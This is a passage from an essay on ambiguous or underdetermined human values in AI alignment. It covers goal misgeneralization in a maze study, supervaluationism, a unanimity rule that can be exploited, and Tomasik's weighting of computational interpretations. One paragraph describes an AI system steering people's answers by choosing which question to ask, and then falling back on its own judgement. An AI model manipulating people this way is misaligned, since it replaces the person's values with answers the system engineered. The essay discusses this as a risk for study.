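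Asking a useful question requires first finding a case where the candidates differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to do this during training. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner does well on average. An adversary chooses the mazes where the mouse's regret is greatest, which means moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

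They prove that ordinary training can accept a corner-seeking mouse if the mazes that separate the two goals are rare enough. But if a mouse's worst regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average result is within ε of the best for any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. They also show that choosing mazes by the lowest reward can fail, because the adversary may pick mazes where no mouse could do well.

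This regret is measured over mazes where the cheese is the known goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in the unusual mazes. The same search could find rooms where only one lamp is lit, but somebody would still have to say which lamp counts.

The way we ask can affect the answer. Someone who would say yes to "Do you want light to cook by?" might also say yes to "Do you want light to find your coat by?". If an AI system can predict these answers, it can choose the map by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong suggests giving the system examples of manipulative and honest questions, so that it can prefer the honest ones. But he expects that a sufficiently capable system could eventually get either answer using only questions that pass as honest. It would then have nothing left to learn from people, and would have to rely on its own judgement, with extra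 caution.

### When there may be no fact to learn

All this assumes that one of the maps is the intended one. Another view is that a conflict shows that the original value was indeterminate. Perhaps the person never needed to distinguish the two lamps, and nothing in their intentions, past choices or use of words favours either.

Armstrong's discussion of happiness supports this view for some concepts. At present, happy people usually smile, say that they are happy, and remember their own past. He asks whether a person who can't form new memories, or a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever, should count as truly happy, and he calls this a judgement call. The judgement matters if a system is trying to increase happiness, because the system could sacrifice the wellbeing of anyone the definition excludes. When our principles for extending a value support several answers, he suggests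 taking a cautious mixture of them and accepting that we will never learn more.

The unanimity rule fits supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vague words that Kit Fine set out in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975). On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If all three pairings are acceptable, "(1,1,1,1) is at least as good as (1,1,0,0)" is true, while "(1,0,1,0) is better than (1,1,0,0)" is neither true nor false.

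This account has an odd feature, which also appears in the voting example. "One of (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1) is completely divided" is true under every pairing, but we cannot truly say of any particular one of these votes that it is the divided one. Similarly, unanimity ranks a random draw from the three above (1,0,0,0), because under every pairing the draw has an expected value of −2/3 and (1,0,0,0) has a value of −1. Yet it does not rank any of the three individually above (1,0,0,0).

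Unanimity needs no weights and never contradicts any map's ranking, but it often leaves options unranked when we have to choose between them. If we treat any unranked option as acceptable, a series of choices can leave us worse off. Suppose we have a ticket that gives (1,1,1,1) with probability 0.1 and (1,1,0,0) otherwise. Its expected utility is −1.8 under 12|34 and 0 under the other pairings. Unanimity doesn't rank the ticket against the vote (1,0,1,0), so we may exchange one for the other. It doesn't rank (1,0,1,0) against (1,1,0,0) either, so we may exchange again. We now have (1,1,0,0) for certain, which is worse than the ticket under 12|34 and no better under any other pairing. To avoid this, we have to remember what we gave up, or choose one pairing and keep to it.

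Brian Tomasik accepts a similar indeterminacy about minds but responds by averaging over interpretations. He argues that no objective fact determines which computation a physical system performs, because this depends on how we interpret its states. For example, a machine that turns the inputs 0001 and 0001 into 0010 could be adding 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if we instead swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. Tomasik proposes valuing a system by adding up the moral value of the computation under every interpretation, with more weight on interpretations that are simple and would still hold if the inputs had been different.

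These weights express how well an interpretation fits, so there is no hidden answer for us to discover. But even tiny weights can matter if there are enough systems. With a weight of one in a billion, a trillion very simple systems count as much as a thousand that fit perfectly. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Tomasik agrees that people ordinarily ignore such poor fits, but he thinks they matter more to an agent trying to maximise a total. His interviewer objected that by the same reasoning everything would be an instance of everything to some degree, so we would learn nothing about consciousness in particular.

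We shouldn't conclude that a value is indeterminate just because two models leave a question open. If the person who stated the utility was thinking of two households, there is a fact about the pairing even though neither model contains it. The open question may also be about the world rather than about what anyone meant. In the education example from *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge*, we can't tell from separate studies of teachers and neighbourhoods whether better teachers raise earnings most in poor neighbourhoods or in good ones. The answer affects where a government that wanted to raise total earnings would send its best teachers. The government could find the answer by studying both causes together, without deciding what "earnings" ought to mean.
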